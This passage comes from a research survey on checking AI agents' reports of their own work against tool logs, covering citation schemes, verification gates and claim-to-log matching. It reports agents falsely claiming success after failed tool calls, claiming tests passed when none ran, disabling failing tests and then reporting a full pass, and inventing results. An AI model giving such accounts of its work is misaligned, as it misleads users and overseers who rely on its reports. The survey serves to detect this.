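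Sometimes the runtime does not control the inner calls, as when it hands a task to an outside agent that browses the web. Basu acknowledges that NabaOS cannot issue receipts for those steps. NabaOS instead checks the results independently, for example by fetching the cited web pages again. Fetching a page again can show that it exists and now contains the quoted text, but not that the agent visited it.

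### Supported and true

When we call a claim supported, we assume that the tools worked and returned correct data, so a supported claim can still be false. A claim can also be true without being supported, as "I fixed the rounding bug" may be.

The simplest cause is a tool that returns wrong data. If a price service returns yesterday's figure as today's, an agent that repeats it accurately will pass every comparison with the log. In Basu's tests, this was the main source of the few errors in answers that NabaOS had rated "Fully Verified". An attacker who controlled a tool could also use this weakness to give false information valid receipts.

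A command can also succeed while leaving a system in the wrong state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ThinkingBox, a test environment developed at Microsoft. Agents handled 507 simulated jobs in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support, such as changing a booking or granting access to an application. A simulated user answered their questions. After each attempt, a program compared the database with the expected state. A few jobs also had requirements for the wording of the final response.

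Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 attempts failed. The researchers then asked how many of the failed attempts would have looked finished to someone who did not check the database.

| Signs of completion | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| A final message that signalled completion and asked no question | 84.9% |
| The same, plus at least one call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The same, plus no explicit error in the last tool response | 67.2% |

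The database was wrong in 98.95% of the failures. It contained a change that should not have been there in 43.3% and lacked a required change in 25.4%.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* summarises this by saying that about two in three failed runs look complete by signals available in a transcript or tool log. That is right for those signals, but a full log contains more than the last tool response. Li and colleagues examined whole transcripts and found that, on average, 79.9% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. A checker that read every entry would therefore find signs of trouble in most failed attempts. The study counts failed jobs rather than false reports, so it does not show how often the final message was untrue.

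One of their cases is easy for a log-based checker because the log shows an error directly before the agent's false claim. An employee with read-only access to an application asked for permission to edit its records. The call to grant it returned an error because he already had some kind of access, but the agent told him, "I've updated your access accordingly."

Other failures leave no error in the log. On average, 10.3% of each model's failures were cases where the agent successfully changed a record but the result was wrong. The software can sometimes add the missing evidence by reading the record again after the change. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that told a hotel guest it had added a request for a quiet room when the special requests field was still empty. Reading the booking again would have put the empty field in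 the log, where a checker could compare it with the agent's claim.

Software can also detect when a tool fails without returning an error. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a detector added a warning to the tool's result when it found such a failure. Across four models, agents completed 90 of 320 tasks with the warnings and 35 without them, even though they had instructions to inspect unexpected outputs in both cases. The experiment measured task completion, not honest reporting, but a checker could also cite a logged warning against a claim of success.

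A more complete log would not expose some of the wrong results in ThinkingBox, because the agent reported them accurately. In one case from Li and colleagues, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay a bill. The log showed that she had already received two payment arrangements in the past year, the maximum for her type of account. The agent granted a third, every call succeeded, and it told her that the account now showed three, which was true and supported by the log. To find the mistake, a checker would have needed the company's rule on payment arrangements as well as the report and the log.

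## Writing reports whose claims carry citations

Even with a complete log, a reader may have to search hundreds of entries to find the one that supports a particular sentence. The most direct remedy is generation-time citation, in which the model cites its evidence as it writes each statement. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on agents that search the literature and write scientific reports, argues that a log of actions is not enough and that every key claim should link to specific evidence.

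### Where the practice came from

Researchers first developed generation-time citation for answering questions from web pages. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early examples, and Bing Chat and Perplexity soon offered it to the public. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first reproducible benchmark for it.

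A model asked for citations may invent them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for them, so every invented reference in the study followed a request to cite. An agent citing its log could also invent an identifier, but a simple lookup would expose it, as with the receipts in NabaOS.

A genuine source that does not support the sentence citing it is harder to catch. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check the citations of generative search engines for this problem. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited search engines and research agents, including products from OpenAI, Perplexity, Microsoft and Google, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

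Some systems score higher on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Even at 94%, about one citation in 17 does not support its claim. On another benchmark, which used real requests to Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. These benchmarks use different questions and scoring, and none involves an agent's log.

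### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed the standard of support that Gao and colleagues later followed. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies specific parts of some body of sources with it, and an ordinary reader agrees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the statement holds at the time in question "according to" those parts.

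One of their examples is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The cited passage doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), so the statement passes. A reader can't check the sentence "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to.

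In a work report, the log is the body of sources and the cited entries are its parts. In the billing example, it is reasonable to say "According to E5, the agent edited tax.py" but not "According to E8, all 43 tests pass". A sentence such as "It passes now" first has to be expanded to say which tests passed, on which version of the code and when. Careful reviewers sometimes disagree because they have chosen different levels of confidence, as they did over whether a successful installation command had created a file.

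### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues turned this standard into two scores that a program can compute. They divide an answer into statements and use a model trained to classify whether one text implies another. The function φ(evidence, statement) is 1 if the model classifies the evidence as implying the statement, and 0 if not.

Citation recall measures whether the citations fully support each statement:

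- A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages together, statement) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
- The recall of the whole answer is the average over its statements.

Citation precision looks for citations that add nothing:

- A citation is irrelevant if φ(that passage alone, statement) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, statement) = 1.
- A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.
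- The precision of the whole answer is the average over its citations.

Suppose the billing agent rewrites its report as four cited statements.

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I opened invoice.py and tax.py." | E2, E3 | 1 | Both |
| "I edited tax.py." | E4, E5 | 1 | E5 only |
| "I fixed the rounding bug." | E5 | 0 | None |
| "41 tests pass, none fail." | E8 | 1 | E8 |

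Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations score 1, so precision is 67%. The first statement needs both of its citations because neither entry alone shows that the agent opened both files. In the second statement, the search in E4 is irrelevant because E5 alone establishes the edit.

The last statement gets full marks even though the agent had switched off the two failing tests. A report could also score 100% on both measures by listing trivial actions. Gao and colleagues found that an answer copied from the top search result, with a citation to that result, scored almost perfectly. They used separate measures of fluency and correctness to catch such answers. A work report needs a similar check that it covers what the reader wanted to know.

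In their tests on ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision when given five relevant passages. Generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest citation recall raised these figures to 84.8% and 81.6%, and left correctness almost unchanged. The same method would work for an agent's report, since writing four versions takes little effort compared with doing the work. The models are now three years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

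### Identifiers written by the model

In the simplest design, the model writes the identifier of a tool result beside any sentence that relies on it.

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, works roughly this way. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours in which about 200 smaller agent runs analyse a dataset and search the literature. A shared store collects summaries of their results. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which each statement cites either a published paper or a notebook (a file containing analysis code and its output).

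Mitchener and colleagues tested 102 statements from three of the reports by asking expert scientists to reproduce each one or look for support in the literature. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for those from the literature and 57.9% for those that synthesised or interpreted results. These percentages are consistent with 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements, so the figure for synthesis comes from a very small sample.

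The experts did not see the cited code or papers, so the study measured accuracy rather than citation support. The two can differ, for example when a true statement cites the wrong notebook or a false one accurately repeats the output of a faulty analysis. The low score for synthesis statements is still a reason for caution about relying on citations, because these statements go beyond any single result. Even when each result is cited correctly, the reader still has to judge the inference. Mitchener and colleagues also report that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong.

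A citation also has to be narrow enough to check. An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code across 166 analyses, or about 250 lines each, so a link to a whole notebook can leave a lot to read. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages instead of whole web pages partly for this reason. In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) promise links to the specific lines of code or passages behind each conclusion. Even then, a report with three or four findings, each with about 25 claims, would take a long time to check by hand.

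TRACER (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents that answer questions about images, requires more detailed citations. The model writes a record with every sentence of its answer. The record identifies the tool call, the part of the tool's output used as evidence, and whether the sentence is a quotation, a compression (a faithful summary) or an inference from that evidence. The inference label would be useful in a work report because it would show readers which claims go beyond the text of the log.

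A program checks that the output has the right format. Further checks, which use a model judge, cover whether the cited call exists, whether the evidence is authentic and whether the relation is reasonable. The training reward combines the results:

reward = correct × traceable × (w₀ + w₁ × cited calls ÷ all calls)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Traceable" is 1 only if every record for every sentence passes, so one bad citation removes the reward for a correct answer. The two weights, w₀ and w₁, set how much the model gains by avoiding tool calls it never cites.

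Yu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested each version on 2,550 questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Traceability | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool use | 70.9% | – | 4,949 |
| Examples with evidence records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |

Learning to cite did not make the model worse at the task. Traceability still reached 91.7% when the researchers removed the strict traceability term, so the term contributed less than its prominence suggests. Removing it had a larger effect on a separate measure of how well the records matched the reference evidence, which fell from 90.5% to 82.8%. A model judge helped build the dataset and score traceability, so its mistakes could affect both.

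This reward would need changes before anyone used it to train agents to report on their work. Admitting that the task failed would earn nothing, since "correct" would be 0. A false claim of success would earn no less than that, and could earn more if the grader missed it. The last term could also discourage an agent from running extra tests unless it expected to cite them.

Agents can also fail to cite evidence they already have. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested agents that investigate computer intrusions and examined attack actions that lost their citation support when the agents had a narrower set of records. Across eleven models, the agents had retrieved complete evidence in 27.3% of these cases but did not cite it. The share was 55.6% under a different restriction on the records. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that a claim is false.

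### Placeholders filled by software

A model can make mistakes when copying a number from a log. Symbolic references, which Hennigen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoid this by having software insert the number. The software stores results as named fields, such as E8.passed = 41 and E8.skipped = 2. The model then writes "{E8.passed} tests passed and {E8.skipped} did not run", and the software replaces each placeholder with the stored value. The software can also link each value to the log entry it came from.

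The data-to-paper system, from Ifargan and colleagues, applies a related idea to whole research papers. It produces "data-chained" manuscripts, in which a reader can trace a number in the text to the code that produced it. For percentages and other derived values, the model can write a formula that software evaluates.

With placeholders, the model cannot mistype a stored value or make one up, and a reference to a field that doesn't exist produces an error instead of a plausible number. But the model still chooses the field and writes the words around it. "All {E8.passed} tests pass" would become "All 41 tests pass", which has the correct number of passing tests but leaves out the two that were skipped.

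Placeholders also need values to insert. If a test runner prints its results as ordinary text, somebody has to write a program to extract the fields. Placeholders don't help with claims that contain no numbers, such as "I fixed the rounding bug", but they could help a lot with some scope claims. The script that Smyth and colleagues used to find which files an agent had touched could supply the numbers for "I opened {files.touched} of {files.total} files". The agent in the billing example would then have reported that it opened three of six files.

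### Gates that refuse a citation

Another approach lets the model write both the value and its citation but blocks the report, or the next step of the work, if the two do not match. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes such a gate for DREAMS, an agent that runs materials simulations. The team is still developing the gate and did not include it in its paper on DREAMS. An early version of the agent invented final results, calculated numbers without using a tool, reused outdated values and reported success when a tool had reported failure.

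In DREAMS, only a tool call can create a stored result. Each result has a unique reference and records the tool, its settings, the value, the agent's reasons for the settings and the earlier results it came from. People mark the settings that most affect the answer as sensitive. For each sensitive setting, the agent must cite the earlier result that supplied the value, and a program checks that this result exists and that its value equals the setting. The agent cannot proceed without this reference.

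The same rule applies to numbers in the final report. A supervisor also decides in advance which results the report must include, so the agent cannot drop an inconvenient one.

A citation can point to a real source with a matching value and still be wrong. In the Michigan team's example, a setting for one kind of calculation cites a test of a different setting. So after the fixed checks, a model judge considers whether each source makes sense. In a test on 62 legitimate cases and 83 convincing fakes, the best-balanced judge, Claude Fable 5, approved three fakes and flagged one legitimate case. The team also used these cases to refine the judge's instructions, so it may do worse on new cases. In one run, the judge used about 10% of all tokens (the units of text a model processes).

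Google's ScientistOne, an agent that carries out research and writes papers, uses a gate at two points. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, built it to meet a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must trace through recorded evidence to a source. The system prepares a paper in several steps:

1. A model writes an outline in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score file, reference or other stored item.
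2. Fixed code checks that every tagged item exists and that the reported score matches the best run.
3. A second model call looks for problems that the code can't find, such as exaggeration and missing comparisons.
4. A model revises the outline to fix the problems, and the checks repeat until the outline stops improving.
5. A model turns the outline into prose, and a verifier compares each claim in the draft with its source.
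6. A model rewrites or removes the claims that fail, then strips out the tags.

The second round of checking is necessary because the model can turn a correct outline into an incorrect paragraph, for example by paraphrasing loosely or rounding a number. Removing the tags at the end makes the final text easier to read, but its readers can no longer trace each claim to its evidence. In a later announcement, *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) say that the system restates unsupported claims conservatively rather than removing them, which differs from the paper's account.

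Across 15 papers, the verifier matched 627 of 639 numerical claims to the log lines they cited. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. Manual inspection found at most two to four real mismatches. The check allows a difference of 5%, which is reasonable for rounded measurements but too loose for counts. In the billing example, 43 is within 5% of 41, so the check would accept the false count of passing tests.

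Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers from ScientistOne and four other systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro. ScientistOne invented none of its 337 references, while the worst system invented 42 of 201. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 also invented none of its 159 references. Both systems with no invented references take them from database searches instead of the model's memory, so this result does not depend on the rest of Chain-of-Evidence.

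The gate was weaker on claims about methods and quality. One ScientistOne paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the submitted code was a fixed routing method that never called a language model. Other papers contained exaggerated descriptions such as "near-optimal", which include no number to compare.

*REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of that name for reporting on supercomputers. Its gate checks more than whether a cited record exists and its value matches the claim. The record must also concern the right machine, metric, unit and period, and come from a source with enough authority. An outage on one machine, for example, cannot explain a drop in use on another. If the records are incomplete, the system can qualify the claim or withhold it. It also distinguishes a search that found nothing from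 a source it could not reach, and never treats an unreachable source as evidence that something did not happen.

On 68 test requests, adding the evidence gate raised the precision of claim support from 40.6% to 90.1%. This is good evidence that a gate can keep unsupported claims out of a report, although it can also raise precision by withholding claims that the reader needed. The researchers wrote both the system's rules and the test cases, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

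The billing example compares the simplest forms of the three designs. Its gate checks only that the cited entry exists and that any number matches exactly.

| Statement in the report | Identifier only | Placeholder | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "43 tests pass (E8)" | Gets through | Impossible | Refused |
| "41 tests pass (E19)", with no such entry | Gets through | Impossible | Refused |
| "41 tests pass, none fail (E6)" | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
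| "All the tests pass (E8)" | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| "I fixed the rounding bug (E5)" | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |

The last kind of statement may be the most common. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims from real coding sessions and found that 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. But the code discarded every database command because each began with a comment. The claim would therefore have been false even with a genuine citation to the edit. All 339 claims came from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point, so they may overrepresent failures that users notice easily.

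### Citations chosen after the sentence

A model can write a sentence from memory or expectation and then find a citation that fits, so a correct citation does not show how the model arrived at its claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness*, Wallat and colleagues distinguish citation correctness, where the evidence supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, where the model relied on that evidence when it wrote the statement.

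For most claims in a work report, this doesn't matter to the reader. If E5 records an edit to tax.py, the edit happened regardless of when the agent decided to cite E5. Yu and colleagues similarly present TRACER's records as links that a reader can verify rather than as proof of what happened inside the model.

A citation may not fully support a claim about the agent's own reasons. If the billing agent wrote "I skipped the two tests because they were out of date", a cited log entry might show that the tests were out of date, but not that this was why the agent skipped them. The reasons that DREAMS stores with each tool call have the same weakness, because the model writes them.

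Choosing citations after writing the sentence can also make the evidence one-sided. An agent that has already decided to report success may look for a passing test run, cite E8 and ignore E7. Reconciliation can catch this whether the agent chose the citation before or after writing the sentence.

Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% when it had passages in front of it and cited them as it wrote, but only 26.7% when it answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Because the second method both withheld the passages and added the citations later, the gap may mostly reflect writing without evidence rather than citing late. An agent can end up in a similar position on a long job if the software has removed early tool results from its context by the time it writes the report.

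Yu and colleagues tested reliance more directly when they built their training data. They removed each cited piece of evidence, ran the example again and discarded the example if the answer and citations stayed the same. This is a sensible way to find citations that made no difference to the model, but it would be a poor rule for accepting claims in a report. A claim with two independent sources might stay the same when either one is removed, even though having both gives a reader more reason to believe it.

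### Whether a duty to cite reduces overclaiming

No known published study tests the effect of citation alone. An experiment could give agents the same tasks with and without a requirement to cite log entries, then compare the number of false claims in their reports.

The closest study, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), examines how models report failures. For each of 100 tasks, six models received a user's request and a record of a tool call that had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test run crashed. The models were given one of three sets of instructions. The first asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the problem. The third required a form with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People then rated all 3,600 responses.

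| Instructions | False claim of success | Invented detail | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and helpful answer | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Prohibition and disclosure | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Four-field form | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The form also worked more consistently across models than the prohibition. Telling models not to make unsupported claims reduced false success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the form, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

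These effects are large, but they cannot be attributed to citation because the form changed several things at once and its evidence field did not require an identifier from a log. The limitation field may have caused most of the improvement by giving the model an expected place to report a problem. That would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that agents concealed fewer failures when they no longer had to give an answer in a fixed format.

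The tasks also made honest reporting unusually easy, because most had only one step and the failure was obvious. Without special instructions, the first three models tested made almost no false claims unless the user demanded a choice from fixed options or asked the model to hide the failure. Every task involved a failed tool, so the study cannot show whether the form would make agents withhold true claims of success. The raters could often recognise the form from its layout, and the researchers do not report having a second person rate the same responses.

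Long reviews are a harder test. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain how they had scoped their work, most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. An agent that has lost track of which files it opened might leave the limitation field blank. A strict requirement to cite could help because it would not depend on the agent noticing the gap. An agent that claimed to have read all 240 proofs would have to cite log entries covering every one, and a program could count the proofs covered.

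## Linking claims to evidence after the report is written

Most agents write reports without citations, so a separate checker has to split the report into claims and search the log for entries relevant to each one. This method works on any saved transcript, and the agent doesn't choose its own evidence. However, the checker can introduce errors by misreading the report or finding the wrong entry.

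### Splitting the report into claims

A language model usually splits the text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, require the claims to follow from the source text, cover everything verifiable in it, and keep any context that affects whether they are true. They do not require the smallest possible claims, because splitting has no clear stopping point. Their example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", divides sensibly into one claim per state, but it could be split further into claims such as "California exists".

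A claim can lose its context when a splitter separates it from the sentences around it. In the billing report, "I changed no other files" makes sense only after the sentence that mentions tax.py, so a splitter has to rewrite it as something like "The agent changed no files [other than tax.py]". Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own splitter, uses square brackets in this way to mark inferred words. To measure the effect of lost context, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the splitter. Some of these differences may come from the search results rather than the wording, and all the splitters ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

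Claimify discards a sentence if its meaning is unclear even in context. This is reasonable for checking general knowledge, but in a work report, a vague sentence such as "everything looks good now" may be the one that overclaims. A checker for agents' reports should show such sentences to the reader as unresolved.

Splitters also miss claims, and a missed claim never gets checked. Over 99% of the claims that the splitter VeriScore extracted followed from the source, but they covered only 56% of the verifiable details. Another splitter, Claimify, was almost as accurate and covered 88%.

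A merged claim joins two statements that need different evidence. For example, "I fixed the rounding bug in tax.py" combines the statements that the agent edited the file and that the edit fixed the bug. A checker that finds the edit may approve the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model repeatedly made this error, accepting a complex statement on evidence for part of it. A hand check in *MedRAGChecker* (2026) found merged claims in eight of 50 sets of claims from biomedical answers.

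The same check found invented claims in three sets, which the next stage flagged because the evidence did not support them. In a work report, such a flag would lead readers to blame the agent for something it never wrote, so they need to see the original sentence beside the claim.

Other manual checks found few serious faults. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 410 claims and found that one misstated its source and 13 lacked context. It also found three omissions. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions. Most were slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits, and none were invented claims.

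The results are less reassuring for text that agents write about their own work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to list the intentions that coding agents stated as they worked. They read 50 passages by hand and judged that 33 of the 171 listed intentions were not in the text. In some of these cases, Haiku had listed an agent's description of a fix as an intention. Haiku also extracted the claims from the agents' final reports, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe no similar check of that step.

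*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested claim splitting on agents' statements in a game where one player is secretly an impostor. The game's software logs where everyone goes. GPT-5.5 split the statements into claims, and fixed code checked each claim against the log. A person found both the claim and the verdict correct in 199 of 200 cases, and the splitter recovered 220 of 223 claims from a sample of statements. But on one group of games, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 71.6 claims per game, compared with 60.4 from GPT-5.5. A rate such as "10% of claims were false" therefore depends partly on how finely the splitter divides the text.

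### What each kind of claim needs

The kind of claim determines which entries a checker has to find.

| Kind | Example from the billing report | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I fixed the rounding bug in tax.py" (the edit) | The call that did it, with a result showing that it succeeded |
| Outcome | "All 43 tests pass" | A call that verified the result after the last relevant change |
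| Scope | "I reviewed all six files" | The full list of items and the entries that covered each one |
| Non-action | "I changed no other files" | A search of the whole log for anything to the contrary |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted roughly 20,600 claims from coding agents' reports. Of these, 62.7% concerned actions, 32.0% outcomes and 5.3% non-actions. They had no separate category for scope, which is a drawback for checking because a system that treats "I reviewed all six files" as an ordinary action may accept the claim after finding evidence for only one file.

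Claims about actions are usually the easiest to match to the log. The match still needs to include the result as well as the request, because an agent can request an edit that fails.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking an outcome claim to the action that verified it, not only to the call that did the work. If the log has no verifying action, they recommend marking the claim.

Breaking an outcome into parts that can be tested separately can help a checker. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method in which a model divides a claim into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient. A claim that a repair succeeded might become "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The model can then make a part specific to the job, for example by stating that a corrected loop processes every intended item exactly once. In the billing case,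 a checker could then look for specific evidence, such as a test that rounds a known amount. The method depends on the model choosing the right parts. If it omits the part about new defects, the agent's claim becomes easier to support than it should be.

Scope claims need evidence of which items the agent covered and a list of all the items it should have covered. A checker is more likely to forget the list. Without E1, which lists the six billing files, a checker could confirm that the agent opened invoice.py and tax.py but could not tell that anything was missing. SAURON, the system for grading agents' work, passes a requirement that uses "all", "every" or "none" only if the evidence covers the whole set. When SAURON handles eight or more requirements together, it checks this coverage in a separate model call. In that call, the model takes each piece of evidence as true and checks only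 whether the pieces account for every item.

Sanayei and colleagues have SAURON search every recorded call before it accepts a claim that an agent never used a particular tool. Searching only part of the log, or shortened versions of its entries, is not enough. Even a complete search shows only that the log contains no call to that tool. An agent that never called a file-editing tool, for example, may still have changed a file with an ordinary command.

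Reports often contain claims about what the agent checked, and these are easy to overlook when the answer is right. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that correctly identified an essay and reported that it had independently verified seven talks and every condition in the question. The log did not support this claim. Many of the models asked to find errors in the run reported none, apparently because the final answer was correct. A checker that treats "I verified every condition" as a separate scope claim would look for those checks in the log whether or not the answer is right.

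### Searching the log

Most log entries are irrelevant to a given claim. *HANSEL* (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and found that they averaged about 12 steps, of which only three held evidence for the final answer.

Splitting a report into claims helps little unless each claim gets its own evidence. In tests on public claims, *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across verdict types) by about five percentage points when each part had matching evidence. On the same claims, giving every part the same general evidence made almost no difference. On another dataset, where the parts had no evidence of their own, accuracy fell by about five points. A checker that gives a model the whole log along with each claim may therefore gain little from splitting the report.

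Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a combination of word matching and a model. Their material was SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls from 205 software projects. A typical session had 59 actions and ended with a report containing four claims. The procedure works as follows:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 lists the claims in the agent's final message and labels each as an action, outcome or non-action.
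2. If a claim names a file or command, a program matches it to the first log entry whose target contains that name.
3. For a non-action claim, the program reverses the test. "I did not modify the config" counts as supported if no entry touches the config file.
4. If these rules cannot place a claim, a model receives it with candidate actions from the session and decides whether the log supports it.

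Rules decided 45.2% of the verdicts and the model decided 52.8%. The model's share is a weakness, because its verdicts agreed with a human reader's in only 56% of a sample and its errors usually favoured the agent. The procedure was mainly meant to measure how much of the log a report mentions, which was about one action in eleven. Matching a claim to the wrong entry matters less for that measurement than for checking whether the claim is true.

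The human reader's own judgements show what a good match looks like.

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions that read files or search the text of test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and two status commands, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Eleven calls inspecting an automated build and some file reads, but no command to create a pull request | Unsupported |
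| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | The command that posted the comment | Supported |

In the unsupported cases, the log contains many entries related to the claim. A search for "test" in the first session would return plenty of entries, but none of them records a test being run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found reports with figures that nothing in the session could confirm, such as "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests" where the log showed a handful of edits and a commit.

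A safer design uses matching words only to decide where to look, so a page doesn't count as evidence just because it mentions the subject of a claim. *DynaRev* (2026), a test of web agents whose instructions change partway through a task, searches for that subject among the pages the agent saw after receiving the relevant instruction. A model then reads the matching pages in order and stops at the first one that contains enough evidence. If none does, the claim remains unverified. This takes more computation than accepting the first match.

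The search should also exclude text that the agent wrote about its intentions. Agents in SWE-chat abandoned about 28% of the steps in their plans, on average. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan instead of the log. This measure is coarse because most reports contain few claims, but it suggests that a false claim may closely match something the agent said it would do. Some plans also appear in the log as tool calls. In 1,211 sessions, agents used tools that create and update a to-do list, and a ticked item reading "Run the tests" does not show that any test ran.

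### The billing report, claim by claim

A good splitter would turn the billing agent's four sentences into five claims. Applying Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's word rules literally gives some odd results.

| Claim | What the word rules find | Entries that settle it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviewed all six billing files | No file name, so it goes to the model | E1 for the list, E2 to E4 for the coverage | Unsupported |
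| The agent edited tax.py | E3, where the agent read the file | E5 | Supported |
| The rounding bug in tax.py is gone | E3 again | None | Unsupported |
| All 43 tests pass | No file name, so it goes to the model | E8 | Contradicted |
| The agent changed no files other than tax.py | Entries that touch tax.py, so the claim fails | E5 and E7 | Contradicted |

The rules reach the right verdict on the claim about the edit, but they match it to the wrong log entry because the agent read tax.py before changing it. The claim about the bug also matches an entry, but only because it names a file that appears in the log. The rules correctly reject the last claim, but by accident. They treat tax.py as the file the agent promised not to touch, so they would reject the claim even if E7 had never happened. If the splitter had not restored the context, the claim would have named no file and gone to the model.

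The checker would avoid most of these errors if it searched the log differently for each kind of claim. For an action claim about an edit, it would accept only a successful edit of the named file, which leads to E5. For an outcome claim, it would find the last change to whatever the claim describes and then look for a later check. For "no other files", it would list every edit in the log and remove the permitted exception, which leaves E7.

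For the scope claim, the checker can get the six names from E1 and apply Smyth and colleagues' line matching. The three untouched files are enough to reject the claim.

### LEDGER: a graph from claims to records

Matching each claim to one or two log entries can hide how those entries relate to the rest of the work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds a graph of the whole session, so a reader can start at a claim and follow links back to the evidence. The system runs alongside an agent without changing how the agent works, and the prototype uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

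The bottom layer consists of trace records. Codex notifies LEDGER at certain moments, such as before and after a tool call, and LEDGER saves each notification along with a copy of the session's transcript. The notifications can miss some kinds of tool use, so LEDGER treats the transcript as authoritative. Fixed code then sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other records, each with a link to the original. If a line is missing or unfamiliar, the code records the problem.

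A model that Kim and colleagues call the tracer agent builds the layers above. It groups trace records into evidence nodes, each representing one piece of work, such as a command and its output. Files, patches, tables and plots get their own nodes, so a reader can open them directly. The tracer then groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases of the job such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.

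The tracer also draws typed edges between nodes.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work |
| uses | A step takes a file or other resource as input |
| produces | A step creates or changes something |
| informs | A result shapes a later analysis, plan or action |
| checked_by | A later validation step checks a change or result |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or a decision |

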